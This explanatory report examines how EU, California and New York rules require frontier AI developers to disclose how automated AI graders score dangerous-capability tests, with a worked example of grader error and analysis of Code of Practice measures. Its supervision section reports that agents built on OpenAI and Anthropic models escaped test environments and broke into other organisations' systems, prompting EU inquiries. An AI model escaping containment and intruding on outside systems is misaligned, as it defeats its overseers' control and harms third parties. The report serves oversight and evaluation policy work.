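# Legal and code-of-practice requirements on reporting how frontier AI models are tested for dangerous capabilities

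## How automated graders score dangerous-capability tests, and how a grader is checked

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests around the time of release and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules requiring developers to disclose some information about this testing. The usefulness of a disclosure depends partly on how the developer graded the model's answers, and developers increasingly use another AI model as the grader.

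Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to mark, since a few lines of code can compare the chosen letter with the key, but they are no longer very useful to developers. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows models approaching perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, clearly above human experts. Models can also find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones, which people can't do in a laboratory because they have no list of options. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols as short-answer questions to make them harder and more realistic, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each question describes a common protocol with a serious error added, along with the failed result, and the model has to explain how to fix the protocol.

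A correct fix can be worded in many ways, so a grader has to read each answer and judge it. Human experts can do this, but they are slow and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, asks each model hundreds of questions and typically collects five answers to each. This produces a thousand or more answers per model, most of them 100 to 400 words long. Testers therefore use automated graders, which are AI models that score another model's answers in place of a human expert, usually with a marking scheme.

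### From question to risk decision

*Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes the institute's procedure as it stood before February 2025. Specialists write a question and a marking scheme that describes a correct, a partially correct and an incorrect answer. They test both on people or models and revise them, usually two or three times. The model under test then answers the question, after some elicitation (work to draw out its full ability with better prompts or tools).

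Next, software inserts the question, the marking scheme and the answer into a grading prompt and sends it to the grader. The institute's published template describes the answer as a scientist's work. It instructs the grader to reason step by step, treat the marking scheme as exhaustive, and finish with one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. If it is unclear whether an answer is a refusal, the default grade is "no answer". This default can affect the score because a hesitant but useful reply may receive no credit.

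Longer tasks need a finer scale. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink), also from the UK institute, describes a test in which the model writes full instructions for a laboratory project and the grader scores them from 0 to 10. Each score includes all the requirements of the scores below it, and the grader stops at the first requirement the instructions don't meet. The institute runs the grader ten times on each answer and takes the median. A score of 5 or more counts as "feasible".

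The evaluator then combines the verdicts into one figure and compares it with a threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI set the threshold for one set of 52 troubleshooting questions. Twelve experts with doctorates took the same test, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile score as the level that would indicate concern. Developers and institutes normally weigh several kinds of test together, so crossing one threshold seldom settles a decision, but the grader's errors affect each figure they consider.

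### What a check of the grader measures

Validating a grader means measuring how often its verdicts are right, usually by having human experts mark a sample of the same answers and comparing the results. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the grader and the experts reach the same verdict. Raw agreement can make a grader look much better than it is when most answers fall into one category, because many matches would then occur by chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two human experts who judged the quality of a grader's explanations agreed 66% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 61% agreement, given how often each expert chose each verdict.

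Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For those two experts, kappa was 0.12.

Neither measure shows whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient. That requires sensitivity, the share of truly passing answers that the grader passes, and specificity, the share of truly failing answers that it fails. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, low sensitivity hides a capability that the model has, while low specificity makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

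### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to questions about a hazardous laboratory technique, and 40 of them truly reach expert standard. The developer has decided that a score of 35 or more calls for stronger safeguards. (All the numbers here are hypothetical.) The automated grader produces these verdicts:

| | Truly reaches expert standard | Truly falls short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
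| Grader passes | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Grader fails | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The score is 34, just under the threshold. The true figure is 40, which is over it.

A developer who had checked this grader could honestly report 82% agreement, since 28 + 54 = 82. Chance agreement is 0.34 × 0.40 for passes plus 0.66 × 0.60 for fails, or 0.532, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532), or about 0.62. Both figures look respectable, and the problem shows only in the sensitivity (28/40, or 70%) and specificity (54/60, or 90%). The grader fails twelve good answers and passes six bad ones, so the score comes out six percentage points too low.

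With sensitivity and specificity in hand, anyone can undo the error. The observed pass rate is made up of true passes that the grader catches and true failures that it lets through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.34 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40. The formula is from 1978, by Rogan and Gladen, and statisticians use it to correct disease rates for the errors of a screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, brought it to automated grading and worked out the direction of the bias. An imperfect grader overstates low true rates and understates high ones. With the grader in the example the switch comes at 25%: a model with a true rate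 of 10% would score 16, and a model would need a true rate of about 42% before its score reached 35. So the error turns reassuring in just the range where the threshold lies.

The corrected figure is only as reliable as the expert check used to estimate the grader's error rates. If the experts' sample had contained 20 truly passing answers and the grader had passed 14 of them, its estimated sensitivity would still be 70%, but the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's, a standard one for proportions) would run from about 48% to 85%. With specificity left at 90%, the corrected figure could then be anything from 32 to 63, so the developer couldn't tell which side of 35 the model is on. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, on a test with an observed pass rate of 30%, needs roughly 200 expert-marked answers, split evenly between passes and fails, before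 the interval shrinks below ten points. A small pilot that shows where to spend the experts' time reduces that number. Poor graders need far more expert-marked answers. As sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, the formula's denominator approaches zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used this method to correct GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of review comments made a similar point. GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94 on 164 pairs with known labels, and the researchers applied those rates to its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They had to assume that the error rates stayed the same across the whole set. That assumption is riskier in dangerous-capability testing, because each new model's answers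 differ from the last one's and are usually better. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen caution that a grader that does well on a weaker model's answers may not do well on a stronger one's. When the institute tested a markedly more capable model or one from a new family, it generally had experts mark 50 new answers for each evaluation and rechecked the grader.

### How well graders have matched experts

Few published studies test graders on hazardous material. The most encouraging comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported preliminary signs that an automated grader matched human experts, but said that settling the matter would take a more rigorous study. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) used the same 48 questions, about techniques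 for making bacteria that secrete a class of toxin. Three biologists with doctorates had marked an answer to each question, and Dev and colleagues treated their average score as correct. The best grader, GPT-4.1 with a single marking scheme, was off by an average of 12.0% of the scale. Three research assistants with at most introductory college biology were off by 18.7%. After Dev and colleagues controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant.

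I would be wrong to read much comfort into

 that result, because the answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model far weaker than the ones that developers now test. The choice of grader also mattered a great deal. With the same marking scheme and the same answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 26.3% of the scale, and by 15.5% once it had to check the scheme's items one at a time.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a chemical and biological study from Beijing, is less favourable. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, score harmful answers on a 100-point scale for how usable they would be. Three specialists marked 50 of the answers without seeing the grader's scores or the name of the model that wrote the answers. The specialists agreed closely with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The grader put the answers in roughly the same order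 as the specialists did, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but its scores averaged 60 and theirs 42. Subtracting 18 points from each of the grader's scores wouldn't correct this, because the gap was smaller for the most harmful answers. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to rank models and make no claim about absolute risk. A risk threshold, however, is set at an absolute level. If it were set at 50, the grader's average would be above it and the specialists' average below it.

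Their grader was also biased toward models from its own family. It scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five other graders, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points above for answers from other families. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had found no such bias in their tests, which were less subjective. *Skewed Score* (2025) presents a statistical model for measuring this kind of bias and any preference for long answers.

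The grader and human experts disagreed most sharply in the UK institute's long-form work. The task was to write instructions for genetically engineering a petunia, a harmless stand-in for more worrying projects. The grader rated 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. When experts re-marked a small sample of answers that the grader had rated feasible, drawn from the various models on test, they downgraded more than 70% of them, usually because the marking scheme required a particular DNA carrier to be named and the grader had accepted generic ones. Pencharz and colleagues treat this as a reason to revise the scheme. Because the experts saw only answers that the grader had passed, the check could reveal undeserved passes but not how many good answers the grader had rejected.

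Automated graders do better on some expert work. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, compared automated graders with a security expert on 60 scoring points and found a weighted kappa of 0.94. It used only one expert, so it doesn't show how far a second would have agreed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between graders and experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 healthcare studies, with a median of 0.69. Even a high correlation shows only that the graders' ranking is right, as the Beijing study demonstrates.

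With a spread this wide, a developer can't use an accuracy figure from someone else's test. It also can't get one by running several graders and reporting that they agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying marking schemes without human labels made graders agree more with one another but no more with people.

### When the model knows more than the experts

All of these measures treat the experts' verdict as correct, but experts disagree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians who marked the same 911 items reached a kappa of 0.51, lower than the flawed grader's in the worked example. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that labels this uncertain can make a weak system look as good as a strong one. It recommends having several experts mark each answer and breaking down the results by how strongly they agree.

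Adding more experts won't help if the model outperforms all of them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a virology troubleshooting test on which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, and concludes that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate what models do. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that models far outperform PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tests.

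A good marking scheme reduces the problem, since checking an answer against a list takes less skill than producing it. But the list contains only what its writers knew. Pencharz and colleagues point out that a valid method missing from the scheme will earn a low score, and a model that is more capable than the experts is the most likely to use one. In the earlier example of 100 answers, if the six "wrong" passes were in fact sound answers that used a method the experts didn't recognise, the true figure would be 46. The measured specificity would still be 90%, and the corrected figure would still be 40.

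Even then, experts may have some useful role. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) notes that specialists who can't pick the right option can often say which options are definitely wrong, and it uses these weaker labels to estimate accuracy. This method suits multiple-choice questions better than long answers such as a ten-page protocol.

Human grading has limits too. Anthropic relied heavily on human judgement when it concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed with the conclusion, but noted that the expert exercises may have involved fewer than ten people, only three of them on chemical weapons. The reviewers expect this sort of expert grading to become impractical as models improve, and they want new automated tests.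 Developers would then rely more on automated graders while becoming less able to check them.

### Six levels of disclosure

A developer can stop at any of six points when it describes a test like the one in the example:

| Level | What the developer discloses | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That it ran a test | "We tested the model on a hazardous laboratory technique" |
| 2 | The result | 34, against a threshold of 35 |
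| 3 | How it scored the answers | An AI model applied a marking scheme written by experts |
| 4 | Which grader it used, with what instructions | The grader's name and version, and the grading prompt |
| 5 | The grader's measured accuracy | 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, with the size of the check |
| 6 | Material that lets an outsider grade again | The questions, answers, marking scheme and expert verdicts |

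A reader at level 2 concludes that the model is below the threshold. A reader at level 3 has reason to doubt this, and one at level 4 can make an informed guess, given how much accuracy varied between graders in the RAND study. The reader needs level 5 to work out that the true figure is probably nearer 40, and level 6 to discover that the experts had missed six sound answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a voluntary reporting standard, covers some of the same topics.

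Level 6 disclosure is risky where the subject is a weapon. Dev and colleagues withheld their biology questions and marking schemes as too sensitive to publish, and Jin and colleagues keep their prompts and raw answers under controlled access. For such material, disclosure may have to be limited to a regulator or a vetted auditor. This risk hardly applies to level 5, which consists of a few percentages and a sample size.

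### The three instruments

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits only the companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, the EU term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The underlying duties in the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2025, whether or not a provider signs the Code. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

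## The EU Code of Practice: what a developer must report about its evaluations

### The law behind the Code

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the provider must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

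Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, and its second section applies only to models with systemic risk. The first point of that section, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and their results. The strategies must include "evaluation criteria, metrics and the methodology on the identification of limitations".

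Reporting results is level 2 on the six-level scale, and reporting criteria and metrics is roughly level 3. The phrase about limitations could require more, but the annex doesn't specify whether it means the model's limitations or the evaluation's. If it means the evaluation's, the provider would have to explain how it looks for errors such as a grader failing 30% of good answers. Even then, a provider that had only ever looked for badly worded prompts could describe that method and wouldn't have to report an accuracy figure.

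### Who has signed, and what the others owe

The Code sets out in more detail how developers can meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. This gives signatories some legal certainty, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

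The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and two of the leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and Moonshot, aren't on the list. Many of the 21 probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to cover.

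A company that hasn't signed the Code is still bound by Articles 53 and 55 and has to show compliance some other way. In practice, the Code may serve as the benchmark for it too. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers either to have signed or to comply with the Code's three chapters by another route. But a non-signatory hasn't committed to filing the report described below, or to filing anything by a particular date, so the AI Office has to ask for its evaluation documents.

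### What the Model Report must contain

Signatories commit to writing a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the EU market. Measure 7.3 lists most of what the report must include about testing. Under point (1)(e), the signatory provides all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It also describes how it ran the evaluations, what the tasks were, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. It compares the scores with any human baselines, and across model versions and test settings.

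The hypothetical developer's model scored 34 against a threshold of 35 because the grader had failed twelve good answers. The developer would have to give the AI Office the score, an account of the questions, and the prompts and tools it used for elicitation. If human experts had taken the same test, it would also have to compare their scores with the model's. (That comparison can mislead if people marked the experts' answers and an AI grader marked the model's, because the grader's errors then affect only the model's score.) The developer could describe the scoring by writing that an AI model applied a marking scheme written by experts, which would be true but would go no further than level 3. The clause sets no minimum level of detail, so it doesn't clearly oblige the developer to name the grader, supply its instructions or give its error rates.

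There is a decent argument that the developer must report more than this. Point (1)(e) is one item in a list that opens with a duty to describe the results of the risk analysis "and any information relevant to understanding them". The word "including" introduces the list, and the chapter's glossary defines it as marking a minimum that other items can add to. The grader's sensitivity of 70% turned 40 into 34, so it is clearly relevant to understanding the 34. The recitals also call for a reading that serves the purpose of assessing risk, and for detail in proportion to the risk, which favours a fuller account when a score is one point below a threshold.

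However, this argument applies only to information the developer has. A developer that never compared its grader with human experts has no sensitivity figure to report. Whether it should have made that comparison depends on the quality standards for evaluations in Appendix 3 of the chapter, not on Measure 7.3.

The same information could also come out under Measure 7.2, which requires the signatory to justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and to give details of the safety margin it used. Under Measure 4.1, that margin has to allow for uncertainty in the risk assessment. The chapter's examples are tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Grader error isn't among the examples but is the same kind of problem. A developer relying on a score of 34 would have to explain why one point was enough of a margin, which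 seems hard to do without knowing how often the grader is wrong.

### Five random samples

Point (1)(f) of Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results independently. The signatory must also include any trajectory (the record of a model's steps through a task) that materially affects the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office asks, the signatory must supply "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples.

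Five samples are useful for seeing what a test looks like, but they are a poor check on a grader. In the worked example, the grader got 18 of the 100 answers wrong, and five answers drawn at random have about a 36% chance of including none of those 18. Twelve of the errors hid the capability because the grader failed good answers, and the chance of drawing none of those is about 52%. An AI Office biologist who came across one of the twelve might not recognise it as an error. The chapter's examples of what to sample are completions, generations and trajectories, all of which the tested model produces. The chapter doesn't mention the grader's verdicts or the marking scheme.

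The AI Office's power to ask for more answers is therefore the important part. A random 50 answers from the example would contain about 20 that truly pass, which is too few to estimate the grader's sensitivity precisely. The AI Office would need a few hundred answers, the grader's verdict on each, the marking scheme, and experts with time to mark the answers again. With all of that, it would have level 6 disclosure. The text gives it a clear right only to the answers, although it could ask for the marking scheme as part of the description of how the developer scored the test.

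### Clauses about the testers and the grader

Under point (1)(g), the signatory describes the access and other resources it gave to its internal evaluation teams and to any outside evaluators. Outside evaluators can send their part straight to the AI Office instead. Resources include staff and time, so the description might give indirect evidence of whether the team had enough specialists to mark a sample of answers by hand.

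Measure 7.1(2) comes closest to mentioning automated graders. The signatory must describe how its model has been used and how it expects people to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A developer that uses its own flagship model as a grader must disclose this in the grader's Model Report. The measure doesn't require the tested model's report to repeat the disclosure or to link the two models. Someone reading the tested model's report might have to find the grader's report to learn that the grader evaluates other models, and even that report might not mention the tested model.

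Some graders will have no Model Report, because the Code requires one only for models with systemic risk that a signatory places on the market. A small, cheap grader would probably fall outside this requirement, as would a model that the developer keeps for internal use. If another company supplies the grader, that company may not know which tests its customers are scoring with it. The choice of grader still matters, because accuracy varied considerably between graders in the RAND study.

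Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to include any available reports from independent external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows and without taking control of publication away from the evaluators. The signatory must also explain why it chose them. If it used none, it must show either that an exemption for similarly safe models applied or that it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The measure doesn't prescribe what the external reports contain, though an outside evaluator may well describe its own scoring better than the developer does.

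### When a developer discovers an error later

Suppose the developer rechecks its grader two months after release and finds the twelve good answers. Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model has been materially undermined. Point (5) gives examples that concern testing, including developments that undermine the evaluations' external validity (how well their results carry over outside the test) and material improvements in evaluation methods. It also covers other reasons to think that the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate".

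A grading error fits best under the last of these, because the test may have resembled real laboratory work well even though the developer marked it wrongly. A correction from 34 to 40 would surely be material because it crosses the threshold, but one from 10 to 8 probably wouldn't be. The signatory then has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update and five business days after confirming it to give the AI Office access.

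Scheduled updates may not correct a score produced by a faulty grader. A signatory must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, but it can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. A faulty grader changes none of these, so the wrong score can stay in the report, and the developer has to correct it only if it finds out about the error.

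### Who gets to read it

Under Measure 7.7, signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report by the day they place the model on the market, except for any redactions that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version needs only the justification for release (Measure 7.2) and information about wider changes in the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). It can omit the details of testing required by Measure 7.3, so people in the EU may have been using a model for three weeks before the AI Office learns how its developer scored the tests.

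Measure 10.1 requires the signatory to keep a second set of documents ready in case the AI Office asks for them. These include a detailed description of the evaluations, with their results and strategies. This wording closely follows Annex XI, and the word "detailed", which Measure 7.3(1)(e) lacks, gives the AI Office a better basis for demanding the grader's name and prompt. The signatory must keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but the measure doesn't expressly require it to include every answer the model gave. If researchers showed in 2030 that a widely used grader had been too harsh, the AI Office could identify the old results that relied on it, provided the descriptions named the grader, but might not be able to grade the answers again.

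Signatories have to disclose much less to the public. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must contain high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards. The measure doesn't mention test methods, scoring or samples.

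| Document | Who can read it | When | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report (Measure 7.3) | AI Office | At release, or up to 15 business days later | 3, with an argument for 4 and 5 |
| Further random samples (7.3(1)(f)) | AI Office | When it asks | Part of 6 |
| Detailed evaluation records (10.1) | AI Office | When it asks, for at least ten years | 3, and probably 4 |
| Summary of the Model Report (10.2) | The public | If necessary for assessing or mitigating risk | 2, in outline |

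The measure doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the signatory makes the initial decision. One could argue that publishing the scoring method is often necessary to assess the risk, because outside researchers find flaws that developers and regulators miss. A developer could answer that the AI Office already has the full report. Several developers publish long system cards (documents that describe a new model, its tests and its safeguards) that go well beyond the required summary, but the Code doesn't oblige them to.

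Hazardous test questions have to stay private, and even harmless ones can spoil the test if they leak into training data. A grader's error rates are safe to publish, but Measure 10.2 doesn't distinguish them from test questions, and a summary can comply with it while omitting everything about scoring.

### Exemptions for similar models and small firms

A signatory has fewer obligations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, which the chapter calls a safe reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can qualify without either. In both cases, the signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

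The new model must then meet three conditions: the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm; its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error; and no known difference between the two models could foreseeably increase the risk materially. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the signatory does not have to provide six-monthly updates, obtain independent external evaluation or publish a summary. It must still file a Model Report that justifies the claim of similarity.

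New frontier models will seldom qualify, because developers release them for their greater capabilities. For smaller improvements, though, an inaccurate grader makes the second condition easier to meet. If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the measured gap between them equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That factor is 0.6 for the grader in the worked example, so a true gap of five percentage points is measured as three. The measured gap could shrink further if the grader marks a new model's unfamiliar answers more harshly. Many lightweight benchmarks are multiple-choice and need no AI grader, which limits the problem.

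A signatory that claims similarity must leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, and Samwald and colleagues list "measurement errors" as one source of that uncertainty. The phrase doesn't mention graders, but it fits grading errors well, and a signatory that ignored a known one would struggle to defend its claim.

Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones (small mid-caps), may reduce the level of detail in their Model Reports as far as their size and capacity make necessary. The chapter sets no minimum level of detail. A small company would want to avoid expenses such as having experts mark 200 answers to check a grader, but a model's danger depends on what it can do and has little to do with its developer's size. Small firms can ask the AI Office for help with arranging outside evaluations.

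### Supervision since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce these duties for the first year they applied. Its enforcement powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk AI systems such as medical or hiring software, but didn't change the powers over general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and, for those built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. For general-purpose models that were already on the market before August 2025, the rules become enforceable in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

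The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. But the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the office's first choice, with formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough. The office could use these dialogues to ask how accurate a developer's graders are. Outsiders would have little way of knowing whether it did, because the information that signatories send under the chapter is confidential under Article 78 of the Act.

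If a provider won't share information voluntarily, whether or not it has signed the Code, the Commission can use Article 91 to demand documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that a provider can face a fine for an incomplete or misleading reply. This power seems to cover questions about grader accuracy. The provider could truthfully answer that it had never measured the grader's accuracy, but the AI Office would then know that the score came from an unchecked grader.

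According to Mätzler, the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. One set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The other, on safety, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft and monitor their use after release. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. Public accounts of the requests don't mention scoring, though the requests themselves may have covered it.

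The office then turned to incidents, after agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from test environments during the summer and broke into other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions also cover how the companies have since changed their risk assessments. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission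 had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The incidents have also raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model still under test. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute makes little difference to reporting for a model that reaches the market, because the Model Report covers the tests that came before release. It matters more for models that developers keep in-house, because the Code ties the Model Report to market release, so the AI Office may never receive one for them.

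There is still little guidance on reporting. The Commission offers providers a form for the Code's transparency chapter, but its page on the Code has no equivalent for the Model Report, so each signatory decides how much to write under "how the model evaluations were scored". The detailed guidance covers other measures. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of who inside a company should be responsible for risk, with a checklist. The AI Office has reported on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

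The Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies that signed the Code, is a more natural place to settle questions of detail. The safety discussion at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring after release and clauses that judge a model by how much risk it adds to what already exists. The AI Office wants to limit these clauses to exceptional circumstances, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The Taskforce could agree at a future meeting on a standard way to describe an automated grader, covering its name, prompt and error rates, without changing the Code. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had mentioned guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow for it.

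The AI Office would also need staff who can use the information it receives. Regrading a few hundred answers about bacterial toxins, for example, requires biologists. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser, whose job includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be the people most likely to report that a developer's grader is unreliable.

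Pour Demain and two other groups, The Future Society and CeSIA, raised the problem in an open letter to EU leaders in November. In Uuk's summary, they complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

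## Whether the EU Code's quality requirements cover automated graders

The quality standards in Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter determine whether a developer must check its automated grader. Neither the appendix nor the rest of the chapter mentions automated grading, so the answer depends on how broadly one reads some general terms. The broader reading, which requires a check, is probably the better one, but it leaves the developer a lot of freedom over how thorough the check is.

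### Three kinds of rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires signatories to conduct evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define a test as internally valid if its results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. External validity means the results are a fair proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so other researchers can check them.

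Grading errors are mainly a problem of internal validity. A test can closely resemble real laboratory work and give the same score every time while its grader marks 30% of good answers wrong. If a second team ran the hypothetical developer's test with the same grader, it would probably get about 34 again, and the match would make the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

The glossary suggests that a developer can show reproducibility by securely releasing enough of its evaluation data, code and documentation to the AI Office. This would help more, because the Office might then be able to grade the answers again (level 6 on the disclosure scale). But the developer could rely on peer review or publicly available tools instead.

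### The argument that developers must check their graders

The definition of internal validity requires results to be as accurate as scientifically possible, with no exception for grading errors. The developer in the worked example reported 34 when the true figure was 40. It could have come closer by having experts mark a sample of the answers and correcting for the grader's error rates. Since this is an ordinary method, it's hard to argue that 34 meets the standard.

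The glossary also lists ways to show internal validity, including "avoiding potential labelling bias in model evaluations, particularly model evaluations involving human annotators", for example through blinding or by reporting how far the annotators agree. The word "particularly" implies that labelling bias can also occur without human annotators. An automated grader does the same job as an annotator when it labels answers, and both methods are easy to apply to it. The developer can withhold from the grader which model wrote an answer, and can report how often the grader and the experts agree.

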